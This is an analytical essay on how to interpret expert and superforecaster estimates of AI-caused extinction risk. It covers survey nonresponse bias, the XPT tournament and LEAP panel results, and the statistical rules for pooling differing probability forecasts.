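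These comparisons cannot detect differences in opinion between people with the same job, country and publication record. Unless we assume something about the 90 percent who did not reply, we can infer almost nothing about the whole population from the 2024 results. Of those who replied, 51 percent answered 10 percent or more. The share in the whole population could be anywhere from 5 percent, if no non-respondent would have given such an answer, to 95 percent, if all of them would have.

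Nobody believes either extreme, so it is more useful to ask how much likelier worried people were to reply. Call someone worried if they would answer 10 percent or more, and let *r* be the response rate of the worried divided by that of everyone else. If a fraction *s* of the respondents is worried, the worried share of the whole population is

*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

| How likely the worried were to reply, compared with the others | Worried share of the population, if 51 percent of respondents are worried |
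|---|---|
| Twice as likely | 34 percent |
| One and a half times as likely | 41 percent |
| Equally likely | 51 percent |
| Two thirds as likely | 61 percent |
| Half as likely | 68 percent |

Response rates did differ by about this much between some groups, such as industry and academic researchers. We don't know whether they also differed by opinion. The median of 10 percent is especially sensitive to such a difference. If worried researchers were even 5 percent more likely to reply than the others, fewer than half of all researchers would put the risk at 10 percent or more, and the true median would be lower, probably 5 percent.

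The claim that the median researcher gives at least 5 percent is less sensitive to differences in who replied. On the "extremely bad" item in 2023, 57.8 percent of respondents answered 5 percent or more. For the true median to be below 5 percent, people with such answers would have to have been at least 37 percent more likely to reply than the others.

AI Impacts also defends the 5 percent figure by pointing to respondents who had thought little about advanced AI. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about it, and their median on the direct questions was also 5 percent. This makes it hard to attribute the median to committed activists. It is weaker evidence about the mean or the share of answers at 10 percent or more, which could differ between groups with the same median. It also doesn't rule out a milder bias, in which researchers who feel vaguely uneasy about AI are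 slightly more likely than their colleagues to answer a survey on its future.

Sceptics may also stay away on purpose. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 people used it, far too few to estimate how common any reason is, but two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow down AI. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

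### Researchers at the leading AI companies

Some researchers are missing from the AI Impacts surveys because they were not invited. AI Impacts finds respondents through papers at six leading venues, where the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have been publishing less and less. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 round therefore think the sample probably contains too few researchers from these companies. A higher response rate would not fix this problem, which is separate from the lower participation of industry researchers in 2023.

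It is unclear which way this moves the results. Staff at leading companies see new systems first, and some have publicly given high estimates, but those who speak up are not a random sample. People who think these companies' products could destroy humanity may also avoid or leave jobs there. The medians for industry and academia were equal in 2023, but that doesn't settle the question, because "industry" ranges from these companies to firms that only use AI.

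### People who work on AI safety

At a 2026 meeting of AI safety leaders, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The table compares their estimates with those of the ESPAI respondents and the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The groups did not all answer under the same conditions, so only the large differences are informative.

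| Group | Median | Mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, general question, 2023 | 5 | 16.2 | 3.2 |
| ESPAI, general question, 2024 | 10 | 18.3 | 1.8 |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25 | 34 | 1.4 |
| Harvard audience before the event, 2026 | 50 (midpoint of a range) | 50.5 | 1.0 |

The choice of summary also affects how far apart the groups seem. The safety leaders' median estimate of the risk was five times the AI researchers' median in 2023, but their mean was only about twice the researchers' mean.

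Safety leaders know the arguments better than most people, which is a reason to listen to them. But most of them presumably chose their career because they found those arguments persuasive. A median from this group leaves out people who examined the same arguments, found them weak and went to work on something else.

If many safety researchers took part in ESPAI, they could have raised its results. AI Impacts uses another survey question to estimate an upper limit on their number. Only 10.3 percent of respondents in 2023 said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly all safety researchers would presumably choose that option. Even if all of these respondents were safety researchers with the same mean as the leaders, 34 percent, excluding them would lower the survey's mean only from 16.2 percent to about 14.2 percent.

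### The organisers' ties to effective altruism

Critics also object to the people behind the survey. The 2023 round received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Scientific American raised the connection in its article on that round. Critics worry that an organisation whose supporters already believe in the danger will, deliberately or not, find that experts agree.

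AI Impacts replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It adds that much of the money went to respondents, to reduce the bias that critics suspect. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't address the possibility that people with a shared outlook choose questions and headline figures that seem natural to them and slanted to others.

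The ties are least likely to have affected the calculations. The team registered its analysis plan for 2023 in advance and published the anonymised answers. Kauk, who works at a German university, reports the same median and mean from those data. But reanalysis cannot correct for who chose to reply or for the decision to ask about extinction.

The names and logos on survey invitations could have influenced who replied. In 2022, Katja Grace tried invitations with different combinations of affiliations, including the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. Response rates were 8 to 9 percent for all the logos she tried, before further reminders. She does not present this as a careful experiment, since she also changed other parts of the invitation. Even with similar response rates, respondents' opinions could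 differ between invitations, because a logo could attract some worried researchers and put off as many sceptics. To test that, she would have to compare answers across the different invitations.

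## What do forecasting tournaments and panels find, and why are their numbers lower?

XPT participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, far more than respondents spend on the ESPAI survey. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent, compared with ESPAI medians of 5 and 10 percent. But the tournament differed from the survey in so many ways that we can't attribute the lower numbers to more careful thought.

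### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Some accounts swap these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction, so there must have been more than 80.) *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the two groups as having different claims to knowledge about humanity's future. The superforecasters' record covers only short-range predictions. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on threats to humanity in general.

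The organisers approached institutions that work on these risks, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and chose the applicants with the most expertise, so the experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The tournament took a lot of time, and 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

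Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains. The two sides exchanged arguments only later. Participants wrote out their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers needed another incentive for the long-run questions. They used reciprocal scoring, which gives forecasters points for predicting what other forecasters will answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends this method for outcomes that no one can check in time. If forecasters expect the others to be careful and honest, their best guess at the others' answer is also their best guess at the truth.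 But a forecaster who thinks the others are all making the same mistake will earn the most points by predicting that mistake instead of giving their own estimate.

The organisers defined their outcomes more strictly than AI Impacts did. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. A catastrophe meant more than 10 percent of all people died within five years. If machines took all power from humanity but left people alive, that would count as neither.

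The table gives the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI, in percent.

| Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| AI experts | 29 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 3 |

The AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. But the gap in percentage points grows, from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. A writer could therefore report that the two groups' estimates converge or diverge over longer periods, depending on the measure used.

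The median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among AI experts. The Australian trade publication IDM, in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, reduced the tournament to a chance of extinction "near 3 per cent". That figure is the AI experts' median for extinction and leaves out the much larger group of superforecasters.

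### Answers from one in 100 billion to 92 percent

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reanalyses the AI extinction forecasts of 163 participants, experts and superforecasters together. The published percentiles are easy to misread because they are yearly risks. The analysis spreads each forecast evenly over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, using the formula

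yearly risk = 1 − (1 − risk by 2100)^(1/78)

Converted back, the median is 1 percent. The 5th percentile is about one in a million and the 95th is 37 percent, which is almost 400,000 times as high. The lowest answer above zero is about one in 100 billion, and the highest is 92 percent.

These figures exclude seven answers of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Including them lowers the 5th percentile to about the second-lowest nonzero answer, which could be anywhere between one in 100 billion and one in a million, and hardly changes the 95th percentile. "Many orders of magnitude" is therefore a safe description of the spread, but any exact ratio between the two percentiles depends on how the zeros are treated.

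The reanalysis also gives a mean yearly risk of 0.12 percent. By 2100, a very small yearly risk adds up to about 78 times its size, while the highest yearly risk, 3.19 percent, adds up to only 29 times. The mean forecast for 2100 must therefore be between 29 and 78 times 0.12 percent, or about 3.5 to 9 percent. So the tournament's mean, like ESPAI's in 2023, is at least three times its median.

Because the answers are so far apart, the median is a poor guide to what participants think is at stake. Multiplying each forecast by the world's eight billion people gives an expected death toll of about 8,000 at the 5th percentile, 80 million at the median and 3 billion at the 95th. Someone who expects 8,000 deaths might reasonably rank AI extinction below many everyday dangers, while someone who expects 3 billion would put it above almost everything else, and the median reflects neither view.

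The forecasts for 2030 are even more lopsided. The superforecasters' median was 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, but their standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points. A few people must have given far higher answers to produce such a spread, and one superforecaster did answer 21.9 percent before the discussions began. The mean must have been at least several hundred times the median, so a newspaper that reported the mean would make the risk seem far greater than one that reported the median.

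The 29 AI experts were less divided about the risk by 2100. Apart from two much lower estimates, their answers were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, which is still a difference of several hundred times.

### Who answered matters more than the date

In 2023, ESPAI's median for the general question was 13 times the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100. The median for the XPT's AI experts was in between, at 8 times the superforecasters' median, and ESPAI's was only 1.7 times the experts'. On a logarithmic scale, about four fifths of the gap between ESPAI and the superforecasters is therefore between the XPT's AI experts and the superforecasters. Differences in wording or procedure can't explain that part, because both groups answered the same question in the same tournament.

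The remaining factor of 1.7 probably understates the effect of the other differences. Many of the XPT's experts had links to effective altruism, and 44 percent had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on threats to humanity, so they were probably more worried than a typical author at a machine-learning conference. If the organisers had asked typical authors instead, the median might have been well below 3 percent and the gap with ESPAI larger.

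Earlier estimates may also have influenced the experts. The background material on AI listed seven previous forecasts, four of them exactly 5 percent. Superforecasters saw the same list and mostly gave much lower answers, but the list could still have affected the experts. No one has tested this by withholding the list from some participants.

The definition of the outcome affects the estimates. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was 5.6 times their median for extinction, defined as the death of nearly everybody. For the AI experts, the ratio was 4. Including permanent disempowerment in the outcome could also raise the estimates a good deal, but the size of the effect is unknown because the tournament had no question about disempowerment and AI Impacts has never asked about extinction alone. An experiment could measure it by randomly assigning similar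 respondents to one of the two wordings, extinction alone or extinction or permanent disempowerment.

AI Impacts has tested the effect of a time limit, and respondents gave only slightly lower answers to its 100-year question than to its general one. The XPT's deadline of 2100 is a little earlier, but it is unlikely to explain much of the gap unless forecasters are far more sensitive to dates than survey respondents. They may well be, since the superforecasters' median for 2100 was more than ten times their median for 2050.

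### Four months of argument

Discussion doesn't seem to have lowered the numbers much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the XPT report, found that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months. The gap between the two groups was there at the start and remained after they exchanged arguments.

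Field suggests that sceptics are often simply unfamiliar with AI safety research. That may explain why some AI researchers answer 0 in a survey, but it is a weaker explanation for the low estimates of the XPT's superforecasters. They had months over the summer to read the experts' case, with prizes for the people who argued it well, and most still gave low estimates.

The exchange was less thorough than four months suggests, though. Participants had 59 questions to discuss, so AI extinction got only a small part of their attention. Posting in the forum was optional, and many participants were tired by the time experts and superforecasters met. Some later complained about careless answers, including higher probabilities for 2030 than for 2050. The XPT also had no comparison group that made forecasts for four months without talking to anyone, so it can't show what discussion would do under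 better conditions.

Karger and colleagues think that participants mostly looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and that this was easier on questions where they did not risk being embarrassed by the result. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-run but not short-run forecasts. These participants also overestimated how much AI risk others would predict. Someone who thinks others share their high estimate has less reason to reconsider it.

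For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, to find out what the disagreement was about. The worried participants, all experts, gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best questions they found would narrow the gap by about 5 percent on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating a typical pair of worried and sceptical participants. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030.

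Part of the disagreement is about how soon very capable AI will arrive. In a survey at the end of the XPT, superforecasters gave a median probability of 13 percent for artificial general intelligence by 2070, here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. Their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225 percent, slightly lower than in the tournament. When the organisers asked them to assume that such AI would exist by 2070, that median rose to 1 percent. Expecting slower progress therefore lowers the superforecasters' estimates, but even with this assumption their median was a third of what the AI experts had given without it.

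A popular but almost untested explanation for the lower numbers is that superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities. They are used to distinguishing 1 percent from 0.1 percent, whereas a survey respondent may regard both as "very unlikely" and type 1 or 5. The Institute ran its experiment with lightning and "1 in X" odds only on members of the public, and experts and superforecasters might react much less strongly. It is also unclear whether practice with small probabilities makes people more accurate about this risk, since no one has a track record of forecasting extinctions.

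### The Institute's 2026 question about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly questions a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose mix of experts differs from the XPT's. According to LEAP (2025), one round in 2025 had 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

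Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That threshold is over 800 million deaths, which is still far from extinction. A Greek version of a Bloomberg column on Insider.gr gives the medians without any assumption about the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. All figures in the table are percentages.

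| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1 | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08 | 1 | 2 |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The experts' 5 percent for this century matches the 2023 ESPAI median by coincidence and does not confirm it. The panel's question counts catastrophes that kill only a tenth of humanity, but not a takeover in which few people die. Its forecast for extinction alone would presumably have been lower.

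Superforecasters' median for a catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13 percent in the XPT and 2.4 percent in the panel, which used nearly the same definition. Four years of rapid AI development seem to have made little difference. But their median for 2030 rose from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, even though the deadline was four years closer. These comparisons are rough because the participants were not all the same. The experts' median for 2100 fell from 12 to 5 percent, but the XPT experts were AI specialists, while the panel's included many economists and policy researchers.

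The Institute says that risk rises roughly fivefold between the slow and rapid progress scenarios. That fits the medians for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 median rises more than twelvefold. Bloomberg's column reports that assuming rapid progress roughly doubles the odds, because it compares the rapid scenario with forecasts that assume no particular pace of progress. Both descriptions are fair, but a reader who sees both may think that one is wrong.

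It is harder to tell how likely the panel considers the rapid scenario. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, a reader pointed out that respondents had to predict what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030. Someone who is 99 percent sure that 30 percent of panellists will choose the slow scenario should answer 30. The answer is a forecast of vote share, and the reader doubted that anyone should treat it as the probability of the scenario.

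The superforecasters' lower numbers seem to be specific to the largest disasters. When the panel estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median expert 62 percent. In their written explanations, some forecasters argued that smaller disasters would serve as a warning and lead governments to act before a tenth of humanity died.

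### Disagreement between experts and doubt within each one

A spread of answers shows how much experts disagree with each other, but not how unsure each of them is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty in the panel's forecasts. They found that each accounts for roughly half of the total variation across all questions.

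The calculation divides the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

Suppose one expert predicts that some quantity will be 40 and another predicts 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. Each expert's own uncertainty has a variance of 100. The two predictions lie 10 on either side of 50, so disagreement adds another 100, which is half of the total variance. The total standard deviation is the square root of 200, or about 14. A chart with only the two central predictions would show a standard deviation of 10.

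The panel can measure both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty because, for quantities and dates, experts give several points of a range. For a single event, an expert gives one probability, *p*, which already expresses their uncertainty about whether the event will happen. The variance of that yes-or-no outcome is *p*(1 − *p*). For ESPAI's general question in 2023, the mean answer was 0.162, so the total variance is 0.162 × 0.838, or 0.136. The standard deviation of the answers was 0.23, so disagreement between respondents accounts for 0.23², or 0.053, which is 39 percent of the total. The rest is respondents' own uncertainty about what will happen.

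This split assumes that the answers accurately report what people believe, so rounding or a careless answer of 50 would count as real disagreement. Murphy and colleagues' result also covers all of the panel's questions, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophe, so it doesn't show that exactly half of the dispute over extinction comes from differences between people. The finding is still a reason not to read agreement as confidence, since a panel could agree on a central forecast even if every member was very unsure of it.

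### How accurate were the participants on shorter questions?

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, a count that presumably treats different dates or parts as separate questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

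Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened, shown here in percent.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3 | 21.4 |
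| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

Experts did worse on some climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts also predicted almost twice as much direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both predictions were far too high. Across all the questions, experts expected more change than superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

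The AI results give a reason to distrust superforecasters' long timelines, and perhaps to raise their extinction estimates somewhat. But the superforecasters' answers suggest that this correction should be limited, because their median rose only to 1 percent when they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070. Someone who thinks 1 percent is also far too low needs a different argument, about what very capable AI would do, because test scores in mathematics don't settle that question.

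The Institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was related to their views about long-run risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so this record can't show whether the 0.38 percent or the 3 percent estimate is more credible.

Waiting until 2100 won't help much in judging which group's extinction forecast was better. The superforecasters' median implied a 99.62 percent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by then, and the AI experts' median implied 97 percent. If humanity survives, the result will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.03, which is hardly any evidence. Extinction caused by AI would favour the experts by a ratio of about eight, but nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

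The next large group of XPT questions is due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. A yes would therefore be strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but it would not show how likely such a system is to kill everybody.

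## Which single number, if any, is the best estimate of the risk?

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters have a track record that shows whose extinction estimates to trust. A reader who wants one number therefore has to combine answers that can't all be right, and statisticians have never agreed on how. By 1986 there were already enough methods that Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) needed a taxonomy to sort them. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, concluded that "no single process is best in all circumstances". They describe the combined result as, ideally, a summary of what experts currently believe, which is a weaker claim than saying it measures the risk.

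### Four rules and one panel

Suppose *n* people give the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Four pooling rules come up most often.

- Mean: (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*
- Median: the middle answer, or halfway between the middle two if *n* is even
- Trimmed mean: drop the *k* lowest and the *k* highest answers, then take the mean of the *n* − 2*k* that remain
- Geometric mean of odds: turn each answer into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), multiply them, take the *n*th root to get *O* = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and turn that back into a probability, *O* / (1 + *O*)

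In the invented panel of eleven researchers, answers of 80, 50 and 0.01 percent become odds of 4, 1 and about 0.0001. The geometric mean of the eleven odds (the eleventh root of their product) is 0.0465, or a probability of 4.4 percent. The table compares this with the results of the other rules, in percent, and then shows the results when one answer at a time is changed. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest answers.

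| Panel | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 18.4 | 13.6 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 becomes 0.0001 | 18.4 | 13.6 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 becomes 0 | 18.4 | 13.6 | 10 | 0 |
| 80 becomes 99 | 20.1 | 13.6 | 10 | 5.9 |

The same eleven people's estimates can therefore give a risk of 4 percent or 18 percent, depending on the summary method. If the most optimistic person lowers their estimate a hundredfold, the pooled odds fall by a factor of 100^(1/11), or about 1.5, while the other three figures barely change.

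Averaging the logarithms of this panel's percentages, rather than of their odds, gave a 3.5 percent risk of catastrophe. The same method gives a 75.5 percent chance of no catastrophe, so the two results add up to only 79 percent. Scaling both up to total 100 percent raises the risk to 4.4 percent, the same figure given by the geometric mean of odds, which avoids this flaw.

The trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. Dropping two answers from each end gives 10.3 percent, and dropping five from each end leaves only the median. In a right-skewed list, trimming lowers the mean even though it drops equal numbers from both ends.

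### When somebody answers 0

A single answer of exactly 0 has odds of 0, which makes the whole product 0 whatever the other ten people think. A single answer of exactly 100 makes the product infinite, and a list that contains both has no geometric mean of odds. The rule runs into this problem on ESPAI, since some researchers answered 0.

Analysts can leave the zeros out, or they can winsorise the answers, which means replacing every answer below some floor with the floor itself. If the panel's lowest answer had been 0, leaving it out would give 7.9 percent. The winsorised result would depend largely on the floor chosen: 8.0 percent with a floor of 1 percent, 5.4 percent with a floor of 0.1 percent, 4.4 percent with a floor of 0.01 percent and 1.6 percent with a floor of one in a billion.

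With more respondents, the effect of changing the floor depends on the proportion of zeros. If one in twenty answered 0 and nobody else answered below 0.1 percent, lowering the floor from 0.1 to 0.0001 percent would divide the pooled odds by about 1.4. On the "extremely bad" item, where up to 36 percent may have answered 0, the same change could divide them by as much as 12.

Adamczewski tried several floors, each with a matching ceiling, on ESPAI's forecasts of when AI will match human workers. The geometric mean of odds came close to the ordinary mean when he counted everything below 10 percent as 10 and everything above 90 as 90. He considers that extreme trimming, because the survey asked people for dates at the 10 and 90 percent levels. With a floor of 10 percent, the invented panel's geometric mean of odds is also almost exactly its ordinary mean, at 18.3 percent, though the match is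 partly luck.

### The case for the mean

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for readers who can't tell which expert to trust. In its model, one expert has taken all the evidence into account and the others have nothing to add.

The mean also suits decisions in which the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent the catastrophe and would cost 12 percent as much as the catastrophe. If each of the eleven panellists is equally likely to be right, the expected loss without the precaution is 18.4 percent of the full damage, so the precaution is worth taking. Someone who relied on the median or the geometric mean of odds would reject it. Seven of the panellists would too, but the other four give estimates high enough to raise the mean above 12 percent.

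Means also remain consistent across related questions. In the essay's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. By symmetry, each event should get a third, which is what the mean gives. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5 percent, so the total falls short of 100. One commenter suggested scaling the results up to total 100. The reply was that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two. Medians have the same weakness, as the five ESPAI outcomes showed.

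The weak point is the assumption that every panellist deserves equal trust. A panellist who typed 80 without thinking would still contribute 7.3 points to the panel's mean of 18.4. A commenter on the essay gave an example in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which would wrongly suggest that cheap lottery tickets are a very good investment.

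### The case for the median

On the lottery question, the median is one in 100 million, and it would be the same if the tenth person had said 99 percent. Careless answers could move the median to any value only if more than half of the respondents erred in the same direction. This is an advantage in an online survey that takes no account of accuracy and in which some people probably type 50 to mean "no idea".

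But sometimes only the outlier knows the relevant facts. Another commenter imagined asking ten people how likely they were to catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine estimate how rarely such a sequence would occur by chance and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in ten. Because the ten numbers are the same as in the lottery example, no formula can distinguish the two cases without information about the people who answered.

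What we know about ESPAI's respondents does little to show whether the worried minority had found a decisive fact or were merely careless. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject were only somewhat more worried than those who had thought little about it. We would expect a wider gap if the minority had simply found a decisive fact. If they were merely careless, the thoughtful group should be less worried than the rest.

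### The case for the geometric mean of odds

People who prefer this rule object that the mean barely changes with how confident the optimists are, even when the optimists have good reasons for their confidence.

They also point to what happens when experts update on new evidence. Suppose two experts put the risk at 1 and 50 percent. Then an AI accident occurs, and both agree that such an accident is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by three. One can pool the two estimates and then update the result, or update each estimate and then pool them. The geometric mean of odds gives 23.2 percent either way. The mean gives 50.7 percent if one pools first and 39.0 percent if one updates first.

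Statisticians call the first behaviour external Bayesianity. It is an attractive property, but the mean can be defended. The expert who said 50 percent had more reason to expect the accident than the one who said 1 percent, so the accident is also evidence about which expert to trust. If we shift our trust towards that expert as Bayes' rule requires, the weighted mean of the updated opinions is again 50.7 percent. The mean is inconsistent only if we keep trusting both experts equally whatever happens. For a single yes-or-no event, the median of an odd number of answers has the same property as the geometric mean of odds, because multiplying everybody's odds by three leaves them in the same order.

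Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, compare pooling with the more demanding approach of treating other people's opinions as evidence and updating on them. If everyone started from the same prior (the probability before seeing any evidence), geometric pooling can give the same result as this approach, while the mean can do so only in trivial cases. Experts on AI risk probably did not start from the same prior, so this finding may not apply to them.

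An extreme probability does not always reflect strong evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives another example, in which two experts predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million, while the other gives one particular sequence a 10 percent chance. The second expert must have remarkable information, even though 10 percent is the less extreme number. Similarly, an answer of 0.01 percent to the extinction question may come from someone with a detailed argument for safety, or from someone who assumes that any specific way for the world to end is very unlikely and has not looked further.

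The geometric mean of odds clearly does better when experts all follow the same stream of evidence but stop reading at different times. Those who read for longer tend to have more extreme opinions, so a rule that gives extreme answers more influence comes closer to the best-informed expert. When a commenter on the essay simulated this situation, the geometric mean of odds beat the average of the probabilities over a wide range of settings.

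### When everyone should be more extreme than the group

All four rules give a result between the lowest and the highest answer, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. The same essay describes two experts who both start at 50 percent, examine separate evidence and arrive at 25 percent. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by three to one. Together, the evidence favours "no" by nine to one, so someone who knows both pieces should say 10 percent, but every rule in the table would return 25 percent.

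*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) uses this idea to explain why forecasters often do better by pushing a pooled probability towards 0 or 100 percent, a technique called extremising. The simplest version raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1. With *a* = 1.5, the panel's 4.4 percent becomes 1.0 percent, and with *a* = 2.5 it becomes 0.05 percent.

It isn't clear that the combined estimate of AI extinction risk should be adjusted downwards. Suppose two experts both started at 1 percent, and separate evidence convinced each of them that the risk was 10 percent. Each expert's evidence multiplied the odds by 11, so applying both to the original odds of 1 to 99 gives 121 to 99, or about 55 percent. Extremising would instead lower their shared estimate of 10 percent, because the formula assumes a starting point of 50 percent. Few people would start there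 when asked whether a new technology will end humanity.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Researchers can test pooling rules on past events. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The paper's method, which averages the log odds and then moves the result further from 50%, was more accurate than several widely used rules. Without the second step, the method gives the geometric mean of odds, which also beat the mean and the median.

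Metaculus, a public forecasting site, offers a larger set of questions. The table covers 847 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, and a typical question had about 80 forecasters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

| Rule | Brier score, all forecasts equal | Brier score, more weight on recent forecasts |
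|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |

The mean came last in both columns, but the choice of rule mattered less than which forecasts got the most weight. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every rule by more than the gap between the best and the worst. On a later set of 330 questions, the scores were even closer, at 0.090, 0.091 and 0.094.

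Extremising with *a* = 2.5 slightly improved the weighted Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes much more severely, from 0.370 to 0.386 (lower is better on both). A method can therefore look good on ordinary questions because it is slightly more accurate most of the time, even though its rare failures are worse, and in forecasts of extinction the rare failure is the case people care about.

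A rule can also score well because it corrects a bias specific to one group of forecasters. The geometric mean of the probabilities, which is always lower than the geometric mean of odds unless everyone agrees, scored 0.114 on the Metaculus questions, better than all three rules in the table. Metaculus users had tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", so a rule that lowered every estimate helped. When the analyst reversed every question, so that "yes" became "no", the advantage disappeared, and in a later test the rule no longer scored best.

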